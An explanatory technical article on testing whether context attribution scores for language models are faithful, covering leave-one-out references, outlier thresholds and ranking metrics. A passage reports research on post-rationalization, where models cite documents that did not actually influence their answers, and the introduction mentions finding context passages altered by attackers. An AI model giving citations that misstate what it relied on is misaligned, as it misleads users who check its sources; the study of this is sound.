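# How to test whether an attribution method is faithful: leave-one-out references, mean average precision and compute cost

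## What does it mean for an attribution to be faithful, and what can it be checked against?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its influence on that output. Context attribution applies this to language models that answer from a text supplied with the question, such as search results or a long document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task in *ContextCite* and tested it on three uses: helping to check whether a statement is true, trimming a long text to the parts that matter for a query, and finding passages that an attacker has altered to control the response. All three go wrong if the scores are wrong, and such errors are hard to spot by looking at the scores.

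Suppose a model is given twelve sentences about a concert hall and asked what year the hall's architect was born. Sentence 4 names the architect, sentence 9 gives her year of birth, and the model answers "1931". One attribution method ranks sentences 9 and 4 far above the rest. Another also ranks sentence 9 first but gives sentence 4 a score near zero. Which method is faithful depends on whether the model used sentence 4, and the answer alone doesn't show that. Most people would choose the first method because a careful reader needs both sentences. But if 1931 is the only year of birth in the text, the model could have picked it out without identifying the architect, in which case the near-zero score is correct.

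### Sources, responses and scores

The twelve sentences are the context and the model's answer is the response. A source is one unit of the context that receives a score. Here it is a sentence; it could as well be a word, a paragraph or a whole document, and whoever runs the attribution picks the size. The target model is the model whose behaviour the scores should explain, normally the one that wrote the response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write a context attribution method as a function

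τ(θ, R, s₁, …, sₙ) ∈ ℝⁿ

which takes the target model's parameters θ, the response R and the n sources, and returns one real number per source, the attribution score. A higher score means a more important source. The response stays fixed throughout: the scores concern the words that the model did produce, or a chosen stretch of them.

This definition doesn't say what "important" means, and methods interpret it differently. Some add up attention weights, the numbers inside the model that govern how much each position in a text draws on the others. Some use gradients, which measure how much the response's probability changes when a source changes slightly. ContextCite deletes random sets of sources and fits a linear model to the effect on the response. Another method takes less compute. It uses a small separate model to turn the response and each source into vectors, then scores the sources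 by their similarity to the response. It never runs the target model, so it would give the same scores for any model that wrote the same words.

Methods this different normally disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the wider field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method rests on its own assumptions about what importance is. That seems right for importance in the abstract, but it is less convincing for a definite question about the model, such as how probable "1931" would have been without sentence 4, because that question has an answer.

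### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would mistake it for the model's reasoning and could not detect the error from the explanation itself.

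An attribution can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task.

From this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or answer keys written by people. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because they would have to understand the model well enough not to need the explanation. An answer key records what the model should have used rather than what it did use. In the concert-hall case, an annotator would mark sentences 4 and 9, so a method that correctly identified the shortcut would score poorly against the key. Jacovi and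 Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies what the model computes, so there will always be some input on which the two don't match. They think it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Cause and support

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that two research communities used the word "attribution" for different links between a source and a response. People who build citation systems meant a source that supports what the model wrote, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. People who study training data meant an example that influenced the model to write it, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

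Corroborative attribution compares two texts. A source corroborates a statement if the statement quotes it, paraphrases it or follows from it. The same sources would corroborate the statement whichever model wrote it. Contributive attribution concerns a particular model and what would change without the source. Worledge and colleagues define it for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the example in question. In an appendix, they suggest a version for context, based on what the output would be if the source were absent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues study context attribution in this sense, and leave-one-out scores are also contributive.

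A source can contribute to a statement without corroborating it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the sentence caused the error but does not support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a corroborative method might then return no source, while a contributive method would lead the user to the misread sentence.

In the reverse case, which is harder to spot, a document supports the answer but did not influence it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a document stating that the capital is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. But it may well have learned the fact in training (in-weight knowledge), in which case it could have produced the answer from memory and then cited the document because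 it agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they reserve "faithful citation" for a citation that both supports the answer and causally influenced it. A contributive attribution score should reflect only the influence, so a sentence that the model misread should score high if it affected the answer.

It is uncertain how often models do this. Wallat and colleagues report post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model and added a control. The model answers from five passages and cites one for each sentence. The experimenters then paste four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it did not cite, and run the model again. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the paste,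 it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. These lower rates don't refute the 57% figure, because the model and the scoring rule both differ. The pasted words may also have influenced the second answer, so the test is better evidence that citations follow surface wording than that the original citation was false.

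### Four stand-ins for the truth

Ideally, one would check a method that promises contributive scores by comparing them with the true influence of every source, but that influence isn't recorded anywhere. Even with an open model, a researcher can inspect every number that passes through the network without finding one that is labelled as the importance of a particular sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg list several papers that cast doubt on attention weights, which once seemed to come close to such a measure. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without true attributions, most metrics give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such tests, adds that the available proxies rest on different assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model.

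Every test therefore puts something else in the place of the true influence. Papers often call it "ground truth"; "reference" is the safer word. Four kinds matter here:

- Human labels. People mark the sentences that a reader needs for the answer, and a method does well if it ranks those sentences first. HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, comes with such marks.
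- Removal scores for each part. The tester deletes one source at a time and records how much less probable the original response becomes for the target model, which gives every source a leave-one-out score. Liu and colleagues take the target model's own leave-one-out scores as the reference and measure how well cheaper methods recover the sources with outlyingly high ones.
- The effect of removing a method's top choices. The tester deletes the k sources that a method ranks highest, all together, and prefers the method whose deletions make the original response least probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the fall in log-probability the top-k drop.
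- Cases built so that the answer is known. The tester constructs the context, or trains the model, in such a way that the right attribution follows from the construction. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, mix passages from documents that they used to fine-tune a model with passages from documents that they held back, so they know which passages repeat what the fine-tuning taught.

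Leave-one-out scores and the top-k drop both measure the effect of deleting sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. For k = 1, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it selects the source whose deletion causes the largest drop. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. If the model learned the fact in training, deleting the passage changes little, so the passage scores near zero, and another deletion test gives the same result. That score is fine as an account of what caused the response, but someone who used it to decide which passages to keep as evidence would throw away a good one.

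### Why the choice of reference matters

The same methods can look better or worse depending on the reference. Liu and colleagues built fast approximations to leave-one-out and checked them on HotpotQA against both human labels and the target model's exact scores. Against the human labels, an approximation some 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out lost only 10% in mean average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts the important sources first. The approximations did worse against the target model's own scores, so testing with the human labels alone would have understated the loss. This is probably because a small model also finds the sentences that any reader would need, but misses what is peculiar to the large one.

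Two references can even put the same two explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for each pairing of three published criteria. Two of them are simple to state for a set S of selected sources. Write p(·) for the probability that the target model gives to its original response:

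sufficiency = p(full context) − p(S alone), where lower is better

comprehensiveness = p(full context) − p(context without S), where higher is better

The remaining criterion, infidelity, is the average squared error from using the scores to predict how the output will change under many small alterations of the input.

A variant of the concert-hall text shows how a reversal comes about. Let sentence 11 repeat the architect's year of birth, and let sentence 6 give the year in which the hall's conductor was born. With the full context the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90. The other figures are invented too, but nothing about them is strange:

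| Selected source | p with this source alone | Sufficiency | p without this source | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 9 (the year) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Sentence 4 (the name) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Sentence 9 is nearly enough by itself, but removing it has no effect because sentence 11 makes up for the loss. The model needs sentence 4 to distinguish the architect's year from the conductor's, although that sentence is useless by itself. Sufficiency therefore favours the explanation that picks sentence 9, while comprehensiveness favours the one that picks sentence 4, and neither result is due to measurement error.

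Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals exist, but not how common they are in practice. Trinh and colleagues found one real example when they compared four attribution methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the context depends on each method's top two segments. TokenShapley, a method that borrows from game theory, ranked first when they kept only those segments (0.59 of the gain was kept, against 0.38 to 0.50 for the others) and last when they deleted them (0.19 of the gain was lost, against 0.38 to 0.50). This ranking is fragile, because TokenShapley came last on both tests when they used three segments.

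Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever runs a test has to specify what the attribution should be faithful to and justify that choice by how people will use the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a document supports a claim can reasonably use human labels. A developer who wants to find the sentence that misled a model needs a test that involves removing text. Liu and colleagues wanted only to obtain a large model's leave-one-out scores with a fraction of the compute, so the exact scores are the obvious reference.

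## How is a leave-one-out score computed, and what does it say?

With Q for the question and C for the full context, Liu and colleagues define the leave-one-out score of source sᵢ, the fall in the log-probability of the response R when that source alone is missing, as

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where p is the target model's probability and log is the natural logarithm. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over the tokens.

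### The procedure

1. The target model answers the question with the full context, and the tester stores the exact tokens of the answer.
2. The model reads the question, the full context and the stored answer, and the tester adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
3. The tester deletes one source, gives the model the shortened context with the same stored answer, and adds up the log-probabilities again.
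4. The tester subtracts this total from the full-context total, puts the source back and repeats step 3 with the next source.

The model generates text only in step 1. After that, it takes the stored answer as input, and a single forward pass (one run through the network) gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

Step 3 involves a choice that the formula does not show. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies explanations that work by removing features according to how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. Leave-one-out scores for context normally delete the source from the text, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a placeholder could replace it. The behaviour explained is the log-probability of the stored response, and the summary is a single difference from its value under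 the full context.

### An example with twelve sentences

Suppose the question is from which port an expedition's ship sailed. Sentence 3 of the context names the ship as the *Petrel*, sentence 9 says that the *Petrel* sailed from Bergen, and the other ten sentences concern the crew, the weather and some other ships. The model answers "The ship sailed from Bergen", with a log-probability of −2.0. That is a probability of only 0.14, but the model could have given the same answer in many other wordings. The scores, which are invented, are as follows:

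| Deleted sentence | Log-probability without it | Score | Probability with it ÷ probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −8.0 | 6.0 | 403 |
| 4 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| 5 | −1.9 | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 7 | −2.3 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −7.0 | 5.0 | 148 |
| 10 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 11 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
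| 12 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 1.22 |

A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the score of 6.0 means the response is e⁶ ≈ 403 times as probable with sentence 3 as without it. A source that doubles the probability of the response scores 0.69. Of the other sentences, only sentence 9 comes near that.

### Why the response stays fixed

If the model wrote a new answer after each deletion, it might write "Hull", or "Bergen was the port", or that the text doesn't give the port. The tester would then need a rule for measuring how far each new answer is from the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses such rules for commercial models that return only text. One rule turns both answers into vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. If the model picks its words partly at random, the new answer may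 differ for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

Using a fixed response avoids both problems and also detects effects too small to change the wording. But the tester then needs probabilities for tokens that the model would no longer choose, such as "Bergen" when sentence 9 is removed. A service that reports only the few most likely tokens may omit these, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the whole vocabulary when they use log-probabilities.

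Another approach is to replace text instead of deleting it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples a sentence in a model's written reasoning to see how much that sentence matters. The new sentence often has the same content as the old one because the surrounding text allows little else, so the paper adds a measure that uses only resamples with a different meaning.

### Negative scores

Sentences 5 and 11 have negative scores, so the response is slightly more probable without them. Sentence 11 might be about another ship that sailed from Hull, which would shift a little probability towards the wrong port.

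Earlier work on feature attribution had also found negative scores. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. One review called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", and the network was more confident that the review was negative when the word "revelatory" was erased. Li and colleagues used such cases to find the words that caused a network to make errors.

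Context attribution scores each source by its effect on the model's own response, which may be wrong. A negative score means that the source makes that response less likely. If the model had wrongly answered "Hull", sentence 9 could well have a negative score because it supports the correct answer.

### Response length

Because the log-probability is a sum over tokens, long responses tend to have larger scores. A score of 6.0 can come from one word that becomes 403 times less probable, or from 200 tokens that each become 3% less probable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same average for AI agents, where a source is a whole step, such as a user's message or a tool call with its result.

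If the answer about the *Petrel* has eight tokens, averaging turns 6.0 into 0.75 and 5.0 into 0.625. All twelve scores are divided by eight, so their order stays the same. Averaging matters when comparing scores across responses or applying a fixed threshold, where it can make an influential source look negligible. For example, a source that decides one word in a response of 100 tokens may have an average score of 0.06.

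Scoring only the words of interest is often better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the probability of a chosen statement given the context, the question and the response up to that point. The earlier part of the response can then hide a source's influence. If the model had written "The *Petrel* carried the expedition. It sailed from Bergen", sentence 3 would probably have little effect on the probability of the second statement, because the response has already named the ship.

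Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a related signal for finding unsupported sentences: the difference between having the full context and having none, averaged over each sentence of an answer. Averaging by sentence takes no additional passes, since every pass already gives a value for each token. On three benchmarks, sentence-level averages beat whole-answer averages by 0.033 to 0.071 in AUC, the probability that an unsupported sentence is ranked as more suspicious than a supported one. The gain is modest but consistent with the idea that averaging over a whole answer dilutes the signal.

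### What a score establishes

The 6.0 for sentence 3 measures how one deletion affects one response from one model. Another model can give a very different score for the same text. Li and colleagues trained three networks on the same film reviews. By their measure, the importance of the word "greatest" was 9.5 in one network, 5.6 in another and 0.7 in the simplest.

A high score doesn't show that the task requires the source, either. Li and colleagues also erased single dimensions from word vectors. In one widely used set of vectors, dimension 31 dominated nearly every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant, and when they removed both, the retrained networks performed as well as before. So the original networks depended heavily on a dimension that the tasks didn't require. A low score also doesn't show that the model ignored a source. *Cited but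 Unused* (2026) points out that other sources or the model's memory may make up for the loss.

Leave-one-out scores can count the same loss more than once, so they aren't shares of credit for the answer. Suppose that deleting both sentence 3 and sentence 9 lowers the log-probability from −2.0 to −8.5. The joint loss is 6.5, but the two scores add up to 11.0. Deleting either sentence alone already breaks the chain from expedition to ship to port, so both scores include most of the same loss.

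One can still turn the scores into percentages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* sets negative scores to zero and divides each remaining score by their total. It then compares each passage's share with an equal split. Here the total is 12.0, so sentence 3 gets 50% and sentence 9 gets 42%. These percentages depend on the division, so the deletions alone don't imply them.

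Shapley values, which come from game theory, are designed to divide credit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) contrasts leave-one-out, which measures the effect of a single deletion from the full input, with Shapley values, which average a source's contribution across subsets of the input. Shapley values do add up to the total effect, but calculating them exactly requires the model's output for every subset, and twelve sentences have 4,096 subsets.

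### Same function, same scores

A leave-one-out score also doesn't show how the model used a sentence. It depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they work differently inside. This property is called implementation invariance, and not every attribution method has it.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show the difference with a product of three numbers, y = x₁·x₂·x₃. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a cheaper method that starts from the output and works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the quantities that produced it. At a multiplication, the rule that You and colleagues examine gives half to each factor. Let the inputs be 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. A network that computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃ first splits the 24 into 12 for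 x₃ and 12 for the product x₁·x₂, and then splits the latter into 6 and 6. A network that computes x₁·(x₂·x₃) returns the same output for every input, but the larger share now goes to x₁:

| Method and order of multiplication | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

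Leave-one-out removes an input by setting it to zero. Any one zero makes the product zero, so each input scores 24 in both networks. In a purely linear network the two methods agree, because both score an input as its value times its weight. They give different scores when a network multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, as language models do in their attention layers.

LRP's scores add up to exactly the output of 24, but they depend on a bracketing that has no effect on the result. Leave-one-out scores don't depend on the bracketing, and they add up to three times the output. Because they are the same for both networks, they are unsuitable as evidence about a mechanism.

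Leave-one-out scores depend on what "remove" means. If removing an input meant setting it to one instead of zero, the scores would be 12, 16 and 18. In text, replacing an input with a placeholder may have a different effect from deleting it, and Bouke notes that a deletion also shortens the context and shifts the text after it. Liu and colleagues found that an implementation choice, reusing stored intermediate results, also changed the scores slightly through rounding, although it would make no difference in exact arithmetic.

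### The number of passes, and why a slow method can be a reference

Scoring n sources takes n + 1 passes, one with the full context and one with each source removed, or 13 for the twelve sentences. The full-context pass can require no extra computation, because the model already computes those probabilities while it writes the answer. The HotpotQA contexts that Liu and colleagues used average 41.2 sentences, so scoring them takes about 42 passes per question and 42,000 for their 1,000 questions. Using paragraphs as sources would lower the average to 11 passes per question, and using single tokens would raise it to roughly 1,250. Each pass also covers nearly the whole context, so doubling the context length while keeping sources the same size roughly quadruples the total computation.

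Liaw and colleagues show that the scores can be estimated with fewer runs. Their algorithm partly reduces tokens' influence instead of deleting them, and infers all the scores from how the model's output changes under random combinations of these reductions. If interactions among tokens fade quickly enough, the number of runs depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the context. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. Each run takes more compute than a plain forward pass, and the experiments cover only a model with about a billion parameters on a small retrieval task. The algorithm also reduces a token's influence by masking the model's attention to it, which may not have the same effect as deleting it from the text.

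Computing exact scores for every response a product gives is impractical, but a tester needs them only once, for a sample, and can then check any number of methods against them. Liu and colleagues computed exact scores for about 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Once the tester has chosen the source and how to remove it, the calculation has no settings to tune and no random sampling, so any mismatch is by definition an error in the approximation. The same check is far harder for training data, because leaving out one example means retraining the model.

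Even so, Liu and colleagues had to limit context length. They cut the Wikipedia articles in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, to ten paragraphs, and kept only papers with fewer than 60 paragraphs from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Their results therefore come from contexts short enough to score exactly, although an approximation that takes less compute is needed most in longer ones.

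## Which sources count as important in the reference?

Liu and colleagues score each ranking by average precision, which needs a yes-or-no label for every source. Leave-one-out scores are continuous, so the tester has to choose a threshold. In the *Petrel* example, the natural threshold is between 5.0 and 0.3, which makes sentences 3 and 9 important. However, the procedure in Liu and colleagues' appendix, taken literally, labels neither sentence as important.

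They chose a method for finding outliers because they expected only a few large scores. They cite earlier work on summarising and question answering, which had found that few of the sources in a context have much influence on the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured this directly, using Llama 3 8B on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia pages. For each statement in a response, they counted the sources whose removal changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The count was often small even when the context had many sources, but a long response with many statements could well have more important sources in total.

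### The outlier test

The statistician Bernard Rosner published the generalized extreme Studentized deviate (ESD) test in 1983. It repeats Grubbs' test, an older test for a single outlier, on a shrinking list. In the version that Liu and colleagues give, each step takes the largest of the N scores still in the list and computes

G = (largest score − mean) / s

where the mean and the standard deviation s come from those N scores. The tester compares G with a critical value:

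G_crit = (N − 1)·t / √(N·(N − 2 + t²))

Here t is the value that a t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/(2N). The significance level α is the accepted risk of finding an outlier where there is none. The test divides α by N because any of the N scores could have been the largest, and by 2 because outliers can occur at either end. After each comparison, the tester removes the tested score and repeats the calculation on the rest. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.05 and allow at most 50 outliers.

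For the twelve *Petrel* scores, the first three steps are:

| Scores left | Largest | Mean | s | G | Critical value | Is G larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0 | 0.975 | 2.129 | 2.361 | 2.412 | No |
| 11 | 5.0 | 0.518 | 1.493 | 3.001 | 2.355 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 1.539 | 2.290 | No |

The 6.0 fails because the 5.0 raises the mean and, more importantly, the standard deviation. Without sentence 9, the 6.0 would have a G of 3.01 and pass easily. Statisticians use the term masking when one outlier hides another in this way.

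### When to stop

According to the appendix, the process stops at the first failing score or at the limit of 50. On the *Petrel* scores, it stops at the first step, so no source counts as important.

Rosner's procedure continues past that point. *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it. The tester chooses an upper limit r, carries out all r steps even if some fail, and finds the last step at which the statistic exceeds its critical value. Every score removed up to and including that step is an outlier. Step 2 is the last to pass here, so both sentences count as important.

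NIST warns that stopping at the first non-significant test can miss outliers, and illustrates this with 54 values from Rosner's paper. The first two test statistics are below their critical values (3.118 against 3.158, then 2.942 against 3.151), but the third exceeds its critical value (3.179 against 3.143). Rosner's rule therefore finds three outliers that stopping at the first test would have missed.

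It isn't clear which rule produced the published results. The README for Liu and colleagues' released code covers how to run the attribution methods but doesn't mention the outlier test. The appendix may just describe a standard implementation loosely.

How much the difference matters depends on the length of the context and the number of strong sources. Suppose that m of N sources share one high score and the rest score zero. The first statistic is then

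G = √((N − m)(N − 1) / (m·N))

however high the shared score is. Two equal scores among twelve give 2.14, so stopping early would miss them even if each source made the response a million times more probable. HotpotQA contexts average about 41 sentences, for which the critical value is 3.05. Two equal scores give 4.36 there and three give 3.52, but four give 3.00 and hide one another completely. So masking should do little harm on questions that turn on two or three sentences in a context of that length. It is a bigger risk in short contexts, and for answers that draw on many sources about equally.

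### One end or both

The G that Liu and colleagues use can detect only unusually high scores, but their critical value is for a test of both ends. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* uses α/N instead of α/(2N) when testing only one end. The mismatch makes the test stricter than its stated 5%, so with no real outliers, the first step would give a false alarm only about 2.5% of the time.

In the *Petrel* example, this changes the result. The one-sided critical value for twelve scores is 2.285, so the sentence scoring 6.0 passes with G = 2.361. The sentence scoring 5.0 passes after it, so even the procedure that stops early finds both. However, the correction does not always prevent masking. If both sentences had scored 6.0, G would have been at most 2.14 and the first step would still have failed.

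Standard software may look for outliers among the lowest scores as well as the highest. The Python function *scikit_posthocs.outliers_gesd* does this, so it can label a source with a very negative score as an outlier. Such a source made the response less likely, and a good attribution method would rank it last. If it counted as important in the reference, correctly ranking it last would lower the method's average precision. Testers who use a two-sided function should therefore discard any outliers below the mean.

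### The limit of 50

Liu and colleagues' examples average 41.2 sources in HotpotQA, 50.1 in SQuAD 2.0 and 38.2 in QASPER, so a limit of 50 rarely restricts anything. This is harmless if the process stops at the first failure, but not under Rosner's rule, where a chance pass at a late step labels every score removed before it as important.

Rosner's rule can mark far too many of the *Petrel* sentences as important. Suppose the tester uses the two-sided statistic, which removes whichever score is furthest from the mean, and allows up to ten outliers. Steps 3 to 8 all fail. By step 9 only four scores are left. Three of them are 0.1, and the fourth has a statistic of 1.500, just above the critical value of 1.481. Step 9 therefore passes, and all nine sentences removed by then, out of twelve, count as important, including one that scored −0.2. With a limit of five, the same procedure returns only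 sentences 3 and 9. Rounding the invented scores to one decimal place helped to produce the nine-sentence result, but tests on a handful of values are unreliable anyway. NIST describes the critical values as reasonably accurate only from about 15 observations.

EnvStats' *Rosner's Test for Outliers*, the manual page for an implementation in the statistics language R, gives simulated false-alarm rates for normally distributed data. With twelve observations and a nominal rate of 5%, the simulated rate is 5.2% when the limit on outliers is one and 11.7% when it is six. With 40 observations, the rate stays close to 5% for every limit up to ten. The software warns users who set the limit above ten or above half the sample, because nobody had run simulations for those cases. According to the version of the manual on RDocumentation, the limit must be at least two below the number of observations,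 so a limit of 50 is too high for an average example in any of the three datasets. Anyone who replaces the stopping rule in the appendix with Rosner's should also lower the limit, perhaps to five or ten.

### Scores that aren't normal

The test assumes that the scores other than the outliers are normally distributed, which may not hold when attributions are sparse. If many sources have almost no effect and a fair number have a small one, the scores have a longer right tail than a normal distribution, and the test would find too many outliers.

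Rosner's rule also judges a score only against the spread of the others. If sentence 7 had scored 0.6 instead of 0.3, the rule would have made it a third important source, with a test statistic of 2.31 against a critical value of 2.29. A score of 0.6 means the response is only 1.8 times as probable with the sentence as without it, compared with 403 times for sentence 3, yet average precision would treat the two sentences as equally important. If the minor scores varied more, the rule would not mark a sentence scoring 0.6 as important.

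A person who looked at a plot of the scores would notice most of these problems. EnvStats quotes US Environmental Protection Agency guidance that calls the test "ill-advised as an automatic outlier screening tool", because the user should first look at the data and decide how many outliers to suspect. Liu and colleagues ran it with fixed settings on about 3,000 examples. This is hard to avoid with so many examples, but a tester could still inspect a few dozen by hand and report how often the labels look wrong.

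### Examples with no important source

Some examples have no outlier. The model may have answered from what it learned in training, the context may state the same fact twice, or many sources may each have contributed a little. An empty set can be the correct result in the first case, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues want a context attribution method to credit no source.

Average precision is a mean over the important sources, so it is undefined (zero divided by zero) for an example that has none. The tester can leave the example out, count it as 0 or count it as 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have no important source and a method averages 0.80 on the other 900. Its mean average precision is 0.80 if the tester leaves the 100 out, 0.72 if they count as 0, and 0.82 if they count as 1. Liu and colleagues don't say which option they chose. Chen and colleagues, who use mean average precision to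 test attributions for AI agents, average only over cases with at least one positively labeled step.

Leaving out examples with no important sources is the most reasonable choice, since no ranking can be right or wrong about an empty set. But it makes masking harder to notice. If the test stops early, an example with several strong sources can end up with none labelled important and drop out of the average. The average then gives more weight to examples with one dominant source, which are probably easier to rank. A tester should report the number of empty examples and check some of them for large scores.

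With them left out, mean average precision also can't show whether a method detects when no source matters. Testing that requires a method that can return an empty set. *OmniTrace* (2026) presents one that traces sentences written by a model to passages, images or stretches of audio and video, and gives a sentence no label when the scores are flat.

### Other places to cut

The simplest alternative is to call the k highest-scoring sources important in every example. Papers that measure the top-k drop, such as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), already fix k for the method's ranking, and a tester could do the same for the reference. Another option is a threshold on the score itself, such as the factor of two that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, which corresponds to a log-probability difference of 0.69. *OmniTrace* uses a relative rule, labeling a source if its score is at least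 1.5 times the mean score of the other sources of the same kind.

The table applies each rule to the twelve scores, and then to the ten small scores alone, as if sentences 3 and 9 had never been in the context:

| Rule | All twelve scores | The ten small scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| ESD as in the appendix | None | None |
| ESD with Rosner's rule, at most five outliers | 3, 9 | None |
| Top one | 3 | 7 |
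| Top two | 3, 9 | 7, and either 4 or 12 |
| Top three | 3, 7, 9 | 4, 7, 12 |
| Probability changes by a factor of two | 3, 9 | None |
| 1.5 times the mean of the others | 3, 9 | 1, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12 |

A fixed k always labels some sources as important, even when none are. This avoids undefined averages, but k has to be right for every question. The relative rule fails on the small scores because their mean is close to zero, which puts the threshold of 1.5 times the mean close to zero too. *OmniTrace* designed that rule for attention-based scores, which can't be negative, whereas leave-one-out scores can be negative and may cancel out to a mean near zero.

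The factor-of-two threshold works best here, and it means the same thing in every context. But scores tend to grow with the length of the response, so a long answer could have dozens of "important" sources. The rule is therefore safest for short answers or single statements. A tester who uses it to find the sources behind a response should also count only sources whose removal lowers the response's probability, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition also includes those whose removal raises it.

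Graded relevance avoids the cut by giving more credit for sources with higher scores. The usual measure in search engine research is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It divides each source's score by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by what a perfect ranking would get. With negative scores set to zero, a method that swaps sentences 3 and 9 but gets the rest right has an nDCG of 0.96. Ranking sentence 9 last instead of second lowers it to 0.82. nDCG reflects the difference between 6.0 and 5.0, which is lost with yes-or-no labels. But because it is relative to the best possible ranking, it would also reward a method for ranking the ten small scores in the right order.

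The problem is worse with a rank correlation. *MaxShapley* (2025), which assigns credit to the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, uses Kendall's τ_b to compare the full ranking with exact Shapley values. Kendall's τ_b counts the pairs of sources that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite order, and adjusts for ties. Of the 61 pairs of *Petrel* sentences with different scores, 40 contain only sentences with small scores. A method that put sentences 3 and 9 first and shuffled the rest would average about 0.33, even though it had found both sentences that mattered. This strictness makes sense if every source should receive its proper share of credit. But Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to find the high outliers, and for that purpose most of what τ_b measures is noise.

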